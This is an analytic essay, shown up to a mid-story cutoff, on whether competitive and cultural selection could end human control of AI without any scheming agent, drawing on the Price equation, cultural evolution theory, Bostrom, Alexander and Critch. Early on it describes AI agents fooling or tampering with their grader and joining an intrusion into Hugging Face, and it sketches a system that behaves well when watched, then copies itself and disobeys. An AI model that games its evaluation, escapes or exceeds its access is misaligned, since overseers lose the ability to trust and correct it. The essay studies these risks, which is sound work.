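# Can selection pressure, without any AI agent, cost humans control?

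## What it would mean to lose control without an agent taking it

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting condition in which people cannot change how society's main systems behave, even when they know what those systems are doing and object. Writers on AI safety usually trace it to an agent, meaning a system that represents outcomes and chooses actions to bring about some of them. Another possible cause is selection, in which a population changes because people or machines copy or keep some of its members more than others. Selection can act on posts, business practices, prompts and AI models, and it does not require anything in the process to want power. Researchers disagree about whether selection could end human control.

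In the usual story, a developer trains a capable system whose goals differ from those the developer intended. The system works out that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. It behaves well under observation, copies itself somewhere safe and then stops obeying. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and the evidence has since grown. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a 2026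 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the drift scenario, no agent takes control. Companies hand pricing, lending and customer service to AI because rivals that do so are cheaper, and each system does what its owner asked. A firm that keeps a slow human check loses customers to one that drops it. Publishers imitate whatever headlines did well last month. After some years most people dislike the result, but nobody is in a position to change it, because each owner could alter only their own system and would lose business for doing so.

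Part of this is already called "passive" loss of control, a category that Uuk and colleagues take from the International AI Safety Report but leave out of their own review. In it, people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Selection would explain why the delegation continues when many people have misgivings, since those who act on their misgivings keep dropping out of the competition. The 2026 edition of the same report, as ASIS International summarises it, describes loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. That wording leaves out the purest form of drift, in which every system obeys some owner but no one controls the systems as a whole.

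The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Within a year of the *Origin of Species*, the American botanist Asa Gray compared the history of boats to natural selection, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about machines that reproduce. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler proposed that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. Butler thought that people were breeding their own successors by building and improving the machines that served them best. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), market economics drives this process. It is unclear how seriously he meant it, because in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he described the machine chapter as a demonstration that a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. Farmer and Belin (1990) made the argument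 seriously in *Artificial Life*, an essay published as a book chapter in 1991. They expected artificial organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years for economic reasons, whether or not anyone studied the subject. Their first example was computer viruses, though they conceded that these still evolved mainly through changes made by programmers.

### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps its most commonly cited summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives them as follows: individuals differ (variation); different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, or differential propagation where the individuals are things that people copy); and parents and offspring resemble each other in how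 much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population will evolve as long as all three hold. In a 1985 version, quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the conditions necessary as well as sufficient, so removing any one should stop the process.

The conditions are very general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and named cultural inheritance alongside the genetic kind. A correlation between parent and offspring is enough, so copies may be sloppy. Nor did he require scarcity: two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. A variant, then, can be any item that people or machines copy with changes, and its fitness is the average number of copies it leaves in the next round. (The Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait moves between generations, makes the bookkeeping exact.)

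A news feed meets the conditions, but only because of what its users do. Posts differ in topic, length and tone. A ranking model shows some of them to far more people than others, often based on engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Ranking only sorts the posts. Users supply heredity when they repost an item, or when a creator sees that a furious caption did well and writes the next one in the same style. Without this imitation, the model would keep promoting posts from the same range, and the posts themselves would not change.

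In a market, the variants are practices, such as a way of setting prices or a rule about when a human reads a chatbot's answer before it goes out. Practices spread when profitable firms expand and run their new branches like the old ones, when rivals copy those firms, and when employees carry habits to their next job. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that selection can work this way even if no manager knows why the firm is doing well. Heredity is looser than in biology because a firm can drop a practice overnight. If firms changed everything at random each quarter, the effects of selection could not accumulate.

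Copied texts are the clearest case. People paste jokes, chain letters and chatbot prompts, often rewording them, and the versions that more people paste become common. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up a population of copied texts in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their twenty AI agents all ran the same language model and differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each round, every agent tried an arithmetic problem. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

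One version of the market charged agents for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they produced and did not penalize mistakes. Over 25 rounds, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Another version fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have schemed.

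The control condition kept variation and heredity but removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, Pilgrim and colleagues could not distinguish this rise from chance, nor could they rule out that rewording by itself tends to make prompts more elaborate. Outside the laboratory, too, a change in content is not enough to show selection, because a body of texts can change when people copy in a biased way, without one variant outcompeting another. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things and arrived at similar systems because individuals shared weak biases in judgment.

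### Degrees of agency

Whether a process lacks an agent depends on what counts as one, and agency comes in degrees. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, assess agency by whether a system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but it has no model of outcomes, because the designer built the physics in, and it never changes how it responds. A large language model holds correlations between prompts and responses and adjusts to the current conversation. A self-driving car models how steering will change its position. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

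Even a thermostat is hard to classify as an agent or a non-agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places it below the minimum for being an agent. *Agents and Devices* (2018) treats it as a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are equally short descriptions of it. The same paper notes that the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, only reacts to the board, yet is far easier to describe as wanting to win than as a list of weights. So how natural it sounds to say that a system wants something is a poor guide to what the system contains.

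A trained ranking model is more agent-like than a thermostat but much less so than a planning system. It takes a user's history and a candidate post, and returns a number such as the probability of a click. A planning system, such as an AI agent told to raise a shop's sales, compares courses of action by their expected results and revises the plan when one fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model can adapt its responses while having no permission or interface to act on anything outside, so the ability to adapt does not by itself distinguish a planner from a ranking model.

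*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents more sharply, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone rebuilds a heater so that it cools. Its thermostat would still switch it on in cold rooms, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known the heater would cool, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy is generally not an agent once frozen, but it is one when taken together with its training process.

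One worry about recommender systems is that they nudge users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. In earlier joint work, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, proposed preventing this by optimising the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that if engineers fit this model to past clicks, as is common in practice, a change in how people react to recommended content alters the data, which alters the model, which alters the recommendations. The whole system therefore adapts to its own effect on people. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, that is goal-directed influence, which the remedy was meant to prevent.

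### Whether selection is itself an agent

If a ranking model plus its retraining can count as an agent, a market or evolution might count too. When a doctor gives an antibiotic, most of the bacteria die, and the few that happen to resist it produce the next generation. Lewontin reports the same effect in RNA molecules. In test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, strands of RNA copied themselves in the presence of an inhibitor, and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original type took 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. If the conditions change again, the population will probably change again, which looks much like the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) accepts the comparison and describes natural selection as "choice without a chooser".

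Selection cannot anticipate the future. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) denies for this reason that high fitness is a real goal of evolution. It argues that fitness is merely what results when things reproduce with small changes under limited resources, and that goals belong to individual organisms. Drug resistance, for example, spreads only after the drug has arrived, and only if some variant happens to have it, whereas an agent that plans could hide before the first dose.

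Philosophers of biology have long worried about this tendency to treat a process as a person. "The algorithm wants us angry" is a recent example of the same mistake. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, notes the popular picture of "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* weakens that picture. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it argues that one cannot presume that selection typically produces adaptations, since the models in which it does rest on restrictive assumptions.

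A model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates an agent's search from selection on a population. An agent with behaviour $f$ searches by trying variants that lie a random part of the way from $f$ to a target $\tilde{p}$, which its evaluator has set. If the evaluator picked the wrong target, the agent still converges on it, and its shortfall against the true optimum never vanishes. The population can still recover, in the sense of reproducing well, because selection depends on how many descendants each behaviour actually leaves and not on the evaluator's judgement. For the same reason, selection could also move the population away from a target set by a wise evaluator.

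The objection is about half right. Selection is an agent, or close to one, on the broad definition, but not on the narrower one, which requires a representation of outcomes. That holds even when the variants being selected are themselves agents, as animals are. The narrower definition is more useful because it reflects what people can do about selection. Nobody can bargain with a selection process, deter it or catch it plotting, and a search for hostile intentions inside every AI system could find none while the drift continued. Yet anyone who imposes a countermeasure has to plan as if facing an opponent who will respond to it, because the variants that evade the new rule are the ones that will spread.

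### Harm, loss of control and three tests

A process can do great damage while people keep control of it. If a feed makes millions of users miserable, but the company or a legislature could change the ranking next month, the users have been harmed but society has not lost control. People can also lose control without being worse off in other ways. Butler expected people under the rule of machines to be "probably better off", treated well like horses and dogs. But he thought that if destroying the machines had become impossible, then "the mischief is already done". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside financial loss or loss of life. Even on that view, it is reasonable to want separate evidence that control has been lost, because a count of injuries does not show whether anybody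 could stop them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals are roughly compatible. Any of these can fail without an AI gaining anything, so the paper holds that people can lose control through disruption alone. It sees a similarity to gradual disempowerment, the argument that people's influence over outcomes and resources may decline step by step. But the definition is broad. The paper itself says that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, and a customer who cannot get a bank's chatbot to correct an error would seem to qualify. A claim that a civilisation has lost control needs a stricter definition. Uuk and colleagues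 describe one scheme that rates cases on severity and persistence, and reserves "strict" loss of control for those that are high on both.

Three tests help decide whether a selection process meets that standard. The first is whether it produces traits that nobody aimed at. The market that charged by the token meets this test, because it produced wrong answers even though none of its rules required them. If a trait exists because an executive ordered it, the problem is the executive's power, and changing what gets selected may do little to fix it.

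The second test is whether people can still reverse the process. Even with an off switch, someone has to notice the problem, enough people have to agree, and those who act have to survive the consequences. Pilgrim and colleagues could end their market by stopping a program. At the other extreme, Farmer and Belin imagined self-reproducing weapons that might be impossible to dismantle even if people changed their minds and reached a consensus.

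The third test is whether the process covers all of society. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group may lose it while another keeps it. When users feel trapped on a platform, courts, competitors and governments can still act on it from outside. Humans lose control in the full sense only when the same pressures also shape the institutions that would have to correct the process.

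## Models of how content and practices evolve

A news feed can grow angrier without selection if people share calm and angry posts equally often but make each one a little angrier when they reword it. To find out whether selection has produced a trait that nobody aimed at, we need to divide the total change between unequal copying and alteration during copying. Price (1970) showed how to do this in *Selection and Covariance*.

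### The Price equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as follows:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is any measurable trait, such as how much a post helps its readers, and $w$ is fitness. A bar marks the population average, so $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average trait from one round to the next.

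The selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar{w}$, contains the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. The alteration term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar{w}$, measures how copies differ from their originals. For each variant, $\Delta z$ is the average trait value among its copies minus its own trait value. The expectation $\mathrm{E}$ averages these differences over the population, with $w$ giving more weight to variants that leave more copies. If every copy is exact, the alteration term is zero.

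The derivation starts with $q_i$, the share of variant $i$ in the population, and $q_i'$, the share of the next round that descends from it. Descendants count even if they have changed, so if someone rewrites a furious post as a calm one, the calm post still counts as a descendant of the furious one. Fitness determines the new share through $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar{w}$. The change in the average is $\sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$, where $z_i'$ is the average trait value among the copies of $i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ splits this into $\sum (q_i' - q_i) z_i$, where only the shares change, and $\sum q_i'(z_i' - z_i)$, where only the traits change. Substituting the formula for $q_i'$ turns these sums into the selection term and the alteration term.

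The algebra applies to more than genes. Price's example outside biology was a course that some students fail. If the chance of passing varies with IQ, the selection term gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who pass, and the alteration term measures any change in their IQs during the course.

The equation follows from definitions, so it holds for every population, and some biologists therefore consider it empty. Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that a team must always score one goal more than its opponent. Frank had already called the equation a tautology, but he finds it useful because it separates selection from everything else, including lightning strikes and new sources of food. A large alteration term therefore shows that something besides selection contributed to the change, but not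 what it was.

Price thought the covariance was no help in numerical calculation but a great help in reasoning. He suggested checking each step of an evolutionary story, such as one about why dolphins play, by picturing a scatter plot of number of offspring against the trait. If the best line through the points would be flat, the story is probably wrong. The same check works for the claim that a platform selects for outrage, which is true only if posts with more outrage leave more copies.

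### An invented example

Suppose a platform carries three kinds of post: tips that help readers, jokes that neither help nor harm them, and false health scares that harm them. The numbers below are invented, and the example assumes that every post is copied without changes.

| Kind of post | Benefit to readers | Fitness | Share at start | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
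| Tips | +1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Jokes | 0 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Scares | −1 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Average fitness at the start is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.16, and the average benefit is 0.30. The covariance between fitness and benefit is −0.148, so the selection term is −0.148/1.16, about −0.13, and the average benefit falls to 0.17 in one round. It turns negative in the third round and reaches about −0.79 after ten. This can happen without anyone wanting to harm readers, since people might share scares mostly to warn their friends. The tips become hard to find, but they don't die out, because a fitness of 1.0 keeps their number constant.

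Now suppose people tone the scares down as they pass them on, so that the copies have an average benefit of −0.5 instead of −1. The alteration term for the first round is 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.5/1.16, or about +0.13, which cancels the selection term. The average benefit stays at 0.30 even though scares and their descendants have grown from 20% of posts to 26%, so a flat average doesn't prove that selection is absent.

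The figure for ten rounds depends on the assumption that each kind of post keeps the same fitness throughout, which is not part of the equation. Frank acknowledges that the general equation contains too little information to follow a population through several rounds. Anyone who uses it to forecast has to add a theory of what determines fitness and whether it will change.

### Posts that harm their hosts

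The example ignores what happens to the people who do the copying. One way to include them, described in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020), is to treat songs (or posts) as the things that reproduce and people as their hosts. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) likewise compares cultural items to germs, which can evolve together with the animals they infect.

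Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scares lose a fraction $d$ of their human hosts. Some people follow the bad advice and fall ill, others leave the platform in disgust, and neither group passes the scare on. Suppose also that humans do a share $h$ of all copying and machines do the rest. The machines might be bots that repost popular items, or AI systems that summarise and republish them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as now both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture. As a share of the copies that would be made without these losses, humans make $h(1-d)$ and machines still make $1-h$. The total is $1-hd$, so the fitness of a scare is $1.5(1-hd)$.

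Jokes are the closest competitors, with a fitness of 1.2, so scares spread faster than jokes only if $hd$ is below 0.2. When $d = 0.4$, a severe harm, and humans do all the copying, scares have a fitness of 0.9, lower than that of tips, and shrink from 20% of posts to 3% over ten rounds. If humans do half the copying, scares and jokes tie. If humans do a quarter of it, scares have a fitness of 1.35 and make up 63% of posts after ten rounds. Scares are equally bad for people in all three cases, but the harm limits less of the copying as the human share falls.

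The formula makes the human route look safer than it is, because it counts harm only when the harm stops people from copying. A post that makes its readers miserable but keeps them posting has a $d$ of zero, so selection will not act against it even if every copy passes through a person. The same is true of harm to bystanders who never share anything. How much chatbot personas harm the users who spread them, and whether that harm limits the personas' spread, are empirical questions.

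In another respect the formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that machines keep copying no matter what happens to people. Bots need electricity, repairs and somebody to pay for them. If losing human hosts eventually deprives the machines of these, a dependence that Lo and Zhao model, $d$ also has some effect on the machine route.

### Learning from people other than parents

If children learned habits only from their parents, a habit that led people to have fewer children would also be passed on to fewer people. Practices could escape this check long before machines copied anything, because people also learn from others. Biologists call learning from parents vertical transmission. Learning from peers is horizontal transmission, and learning from non-parents in the previous generation, such as teachers, is oblique transmission. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits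 this classification to a 1981 book by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, which, with a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, founded the mathematical study of cultural evolution.

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman applied their models to Italy, where women went from having about five children on average to about two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, natural selection explains this drop poorly, because Italian women could surely have raised more than two children to healthy adulthood. If daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, large families should have remained the norm, because a woman with five children would have passed her example to two and a half times as many children as a woman with two. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that women picked up the preference for small families from their peers and from other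 women of their mothers' generation.

In their model, a preference for small families spreads only if women are inclined to adopt it even when a small proportion of the people they know have it. If women simply adopted the most common family size around them, small families would stay rare, because they start out rare.

Learning from non-parents can reduce a person's number of descendants. Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection left people with this way of learning because it is beneficial on average. When one person finds a better technique, by skill or luck, everyone who copies it benefits. But it is often unclear which of a successful person's habits made them successful, so people rely on rules of thumb to decide what to copy. Researchers call these rules biases, in the statistical sense of departures from random copying.

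With prestige bias, people copy whoever has high standing. In Fiji, Joseph Henrich and James Broesch found that people seen as successful in one domain, such as growing yams, were more likely to be asked for advice in another, such as fishing. Copying prestigious people is an easy way to learn from good teachers, but it spreads their useless habits along with the useful ones. In Boyd and Richerson's models, prestige bias can also reinforce itself, making displays of prestige ever more elaborate. Enormous mansions could arise this way, much like peacocks' tails, without anyone setting out to make houses that large.

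Content bias favours a variant for what it contains, regardless of who it comes from. For example, people are more likely to learn and repeat information about social relationships or anything that stirs strong emotion. A content bias can help a rare variant compete with a common one, as the Italian case requires. Guilbeault and colleagues cite experiments by Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich in which minority variants prevailed over majority ones when they suited human cognition better. Conformist bias, an exaggerated tendency to adopt the most common variant, works against rare variants. It is sensible for a newcomer who does not know which local plants are poisonous, but it would have slowed the spread of small families.

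Nettle uses the Price equation to show how prestige could lower birth rates. Here $g$ measures how much a person's behavior favors having many surviving children, and $w$ is the person's cultural fitness, the number of people who learn from them. The selection part of the change in average $g$ is proportional to the covariance of $w$ and $g$, which equals $\beta(w,g)\,\mathrm{var}(g)$, where $\beta(w,g)$ is the slope of the regression of $w$ on $g$. This slope is positive if the people whom others imitate also have many children. But if a prestigious career leaves little time for a family, the slope is negative, and cultural selection reduces the average number of descendants.

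Nettle calls this only a "candidate explanation" for small families. The model shows that imitation could have caused the decline, but not how much of it imitation did cause compared with other factors, such as a rise in the cost of raising children. In an experiment reported in *The Cultural Evolution of Low Fertility*, Newson (2006) had women play the part of an older woman advising a younger one about when to have children. Women told to advise a daughter were more inclined to think that the choice favouring reproductive success was right, whether that meant having a child soon or waiting. If real mothers advise in the same way, a woman who spends more time among friends and colleagues, and less among relatives, will hear less encouragement to have children. However, Newson measured what participants believed while playing a role, not how many children they had.

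Even if imitation explains the whole decline, the women did not lose control of anything. Many presumably wanted smaller families and were glad to have them. The case would show that a practice can spread even though the people who adopt it have fewer children as a result, so biological survival is a weak check on culture. It would not show whether people's own wishes are also a weak check, which matters more for loss of control.

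### Copying that rebuilds

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber thinks that the models above exaggerate the role of selection because they exaggerate the role of copying. When a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student taking notes will usually write it correctly without noticing, reconstructing the word from what they already know. Sperber, Claidière and their colleagues argue that much of culture spreads like this. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but has to infer its meaning from a few examples and some background knowledge.

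Reconstruction can keep a tradition stable even when no single copy is accurate. Children hear people apply "red" to many shades. They shift towards the shade that human colour vision makes most salient, rather than settling on the first shade they hear called red or averaging them all. Because most people have similar colour vision, their errors converge. Sperber calls the point where such changes converge an attractor. The attraction is a statistical tendency, so an attractor need not appeal to anyone. If an engineering problem has only a few workable solutions, those solutions will keep turning up whether or not engineers copy each other.

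Henrich and Boyd (2002) group the objections of Sperber and like-minded critics into three: accurate copying is the exception in culture, inference transforms ideas as they pass from person to person, and ideas rarely come in separate units as genes do. Inaccurate copying is probably the least damaging of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023), an earlier model by Henrich and Boyd shows that conformist bias can correct individual errors, so that a population inherits its traditions reliably even though its members copy poorly. The objection about inference is harder to answer when inference pushes everyone in the same direction, because those errors do not cancel.

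Nettle's simulations show how much learners' errors can change a musical style. Each simulation runs for 20 generations, with 1,000 singers learning their style from five singers of the previous generation. Songs become simpler and more predictable in all three, and the main graphs look almost identical. In the first, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, so selection causes the change. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random but forget a few surprising notes and fill in obvious ones. In the third, singers with complex songs attract more learners, but songs still become simpler because forgetting outweighs the selection for complexity.

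Laboratory work also suggests that alteration can substantially change content without selection. In a transmission chain, one participant hears a story or learns an artificial language and reproduces it for the next, who does the same. Every participant has exactly one successor, so there is no selection, yet grammatical regularity and familiar musical rhythms emerge within a few generations. Because these experiments exclude selection by design, they can't show that it is weak elsewhere. When Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured both selection and alteration, people preferred to read the more disgusting stories and also favoured the disgusting parts when retelling them.

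Claidière and colleagues sketch a more general model. Instead of giving each variant a single fitness, they use a table of impacts. Each entry gives the average number of items of one type that an item of the same or another type adds in the next round. Their example is two pronunciations of the borrowed Latin word "data". Each utterance of "dar-ta" leads to five more of "dar-ta" and four of "day-ta". Each "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" but only 0.1 of "dar-ta", because "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better. If "day-ta" starts as one utterance in a thousand, it makes up 86% of them after 40 rounds. When each type's impact is almost entirely on its own numbers, the table reduces to the ordinary equation for selection, so they regard selection as a special case of attraction.

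In the same example, the result of selection depends on how fitness is defined. Each pronunciation is equally good at producing more of itself, so by that measure selection favours neither. The Price equation instead counts all descendants, whatever they have turned into. This gives "dar-ta" a fitness of 9 and "day-ta" one of 5.1, so selection favours "dar-ta", the pronunciation that loses. El Mouden, André and colleagues note in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* that researchers have no agreed formal definition of cultural fitness. *Equations at an Exhibition*, a 2023 essay, argues that the Price equation can mislead in cultural cases because it is often hard to tell selection from transmission.

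Few people in the field now hold that only selection or only attraction matters. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, attribute much of the quarrel to misunderstanding. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on cultural attraction describes the remaining disagreement as one about relative importance, and gives the example of a folktale that becomes easier to remember. Human memory can contribute to this change through either process. Tellers may choose to copy the most memorable version they have heard, which is selection, or they may make their own version more memorable as they tell it, which is attraction.

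The difference matters for loss of control because it affects which remedies are likely to work. If scares spread because people share them more than other posts, making them harder to share should reduce them. But if people keep rebuilding the same scare from fears they already have, it will return each time it is removed.

The other concerns who does the rebuilding. Nettle argues that human minds pull culture towards practices that worked for our ancestors, or at least resist practices that differ too much from those. This pull limits cultural evolution even when nobody dies or leaves. It presumably weakens when a language model does the rewording, because a model's tendencies come from its training. Attraction would continue, but towards points that no human mind had shaped directly. The model's tendencies may be why accuracy rose in Pilgrim and colleagues' market even without selection.

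### People who notice and respond

These models leave little room for people who notice a trend and decide to stop it. In the invented example, scares exceed half of all posts after five rounds. Suppose that users complain at that point and the platform changes its ranking so that each scare leaves 0.8 copies instead of 1.5. Five rounds later, scares are down to 17% of posts and the average benefit is about zero, instead of −0.79. The Price equation holds in every round of both versions, but it takes the fitness of a scare as given. A claim that people have lost control is a claim that they can't change that fitness. Extrapolating from today's fitness assumes that people cannot or will not change it.

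The models of Boyd, Richerson, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman treat people mostly as learners who follow fixed rules. Their classic versions assume that a person acquires a trait once, from others, and may then adjust it privately. Nettle objects that adults argue for years and change each other's minds, so nobody is simply an ancestor or a descendant. A populist policy may sound good at first but lose support once people question it. How far it spreads depends on the ratio of reasoned conversations to sound bites, which is not a property of the policy.

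Attraction models can represent resistance in a crude form. Claidière and colleagues include a table for a two-party system in which each party wins some votes for its rival, from citizens who want to vote against it. Whatever the starting shares, the parties end up equal. The size of the backlash is fixed in advance, though, and the voters have no means of changing the electoral system. In practice people often respond to a bad trend by making a rule, and making rules takes power that is unevenly spread. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin complained in 1999 that evolutionary models of culture cut out social power, which they considered central to explaining cultural change. (This is the same Lewontin whose three conditions define when selection occurs. He did not think that culture had a real counterpart to it.)

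The vocabulary of selection can also make people look more helpless than they are. Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976 that ideas, tunes and fashions are "memes", which copy themselves from mind to mind as genes do from body to body. One can describe the history of science as a struggle between selfish memes or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, equally well as scientists accepting and rejecting theories for their explanatory power or elegance. Since both descriptions fit the same events, the fit of an evolutionary model is no evidence that the people involved lack control. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, argues that cultural selection is not needed to explain how practices improve, and uses a case study to show how much of the improvement depends on human agency.

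Human responses are hard to model partly because models change them. Guilbeault and colleagues observe that feedback between individuals and society can stabilise a culture but can also set off rejection or revolution, which limits prediction. They think AI makes prediction harder still, because the systems researchers use to describe a culture are increasingly the ones that write for it and act in it. A forecast that scare stories will dominate could lead a platform to suppress them, but it could equally show a marketing firm what to write.

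## The view that selection alone can end human control

People can stop a harmful trend they have noticed if they can change what the platform or market behind it selects for. Several writers argue that people may lose this ability. Making such a change usually means giving something up, and those who do so tend to lose ground to rivals who don't.

### Competition that nobody can leave

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society of uploads, human minds that run on computers. An upload can hire a specialised module to do its arithmetic, then another to handle language, and eventually one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so competitors gradually displace them. The economy becomes enormously productive, but there may be nobody conscious left to enjoy it. In a second scenario, the workers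 stay conscious but do only drudgery, because those who make time for friendship or music are outcompeted.

Bostrom thinks that people have escaped this so far partly because they reproduce slowly and rarely try to have as many children as they can. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Their numbers might double within days, which would push average income down towards subsistence. He wanted to undermine the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good, and did not predict either scenario. He wrote that there was no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that future conditions would favour such traits.

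Although the scenarios depend on technology that does not exist, Bostrom's argument about resistance applies without it. If one country taxes outsourcing to protect a more human way of life, countries without the tax will outgrow it unless the tax also raises its output. Selection then resumes among countries. A government that foresees this may drop the tax before the country has lost anything. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long.

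The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to ordinary life in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In the poem *Howl*, Allen Ginsberg blames the god Moloch for the state of civilisation. Alexander borrows the name because treating the system as an agent makes it obvious how little it resembles one.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. A farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter stops the waste and costs $300 a month to run. If $k$ farms have disconnected their filters, each of them earns $1000-k$ dollars and each farm that still filters earns $700-k$. A farm always gains by disconnecting, because it saves $300 and loses only $1 to its own pollution. But once more than 300 farms have disconnected, every farm earns less than the $700 it would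 earn if they all filtered, and if all thousand disconnect, they earn nothing.

Incentives explain most of this, because the farmers choose to disconnect. Better farmers would not help much, though, because selection would remove them. An owner who would rather lose money than pollute eventually goes bankrupt or sells, probably to somebody with fewer scruples. Alexander argues that harmful practices persist in business generally, even where owners are not greedy, because competitors replace anyone who abstains.

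Alexander names four things that have kept such traps from using up everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Alexander expects technology to weaken them. For example, the need for sleep protects workers from a 24-hour day, but it puts them at a disadvantage when they compete with machines.

If an authority can fine the polluters, people still control the lake, even though competition traps the individual fish farmers. They lose control only if the authority faces the same kind of competition, perhaps from other lakes that attract fish farms by charging no fines. Bostrom's argument about countries is meant to show that the authority would face such competition.

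### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described processes that tend to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out each step. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different moments. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone. Critch thinks that some dangers from AI are similar, and that aligning or shutting down one company's system would therefore achieve little.

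Critch's main illustration is a story about companies. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and competing firms turn it into software for managers. The software reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them. Companies that leave decisions to people fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.

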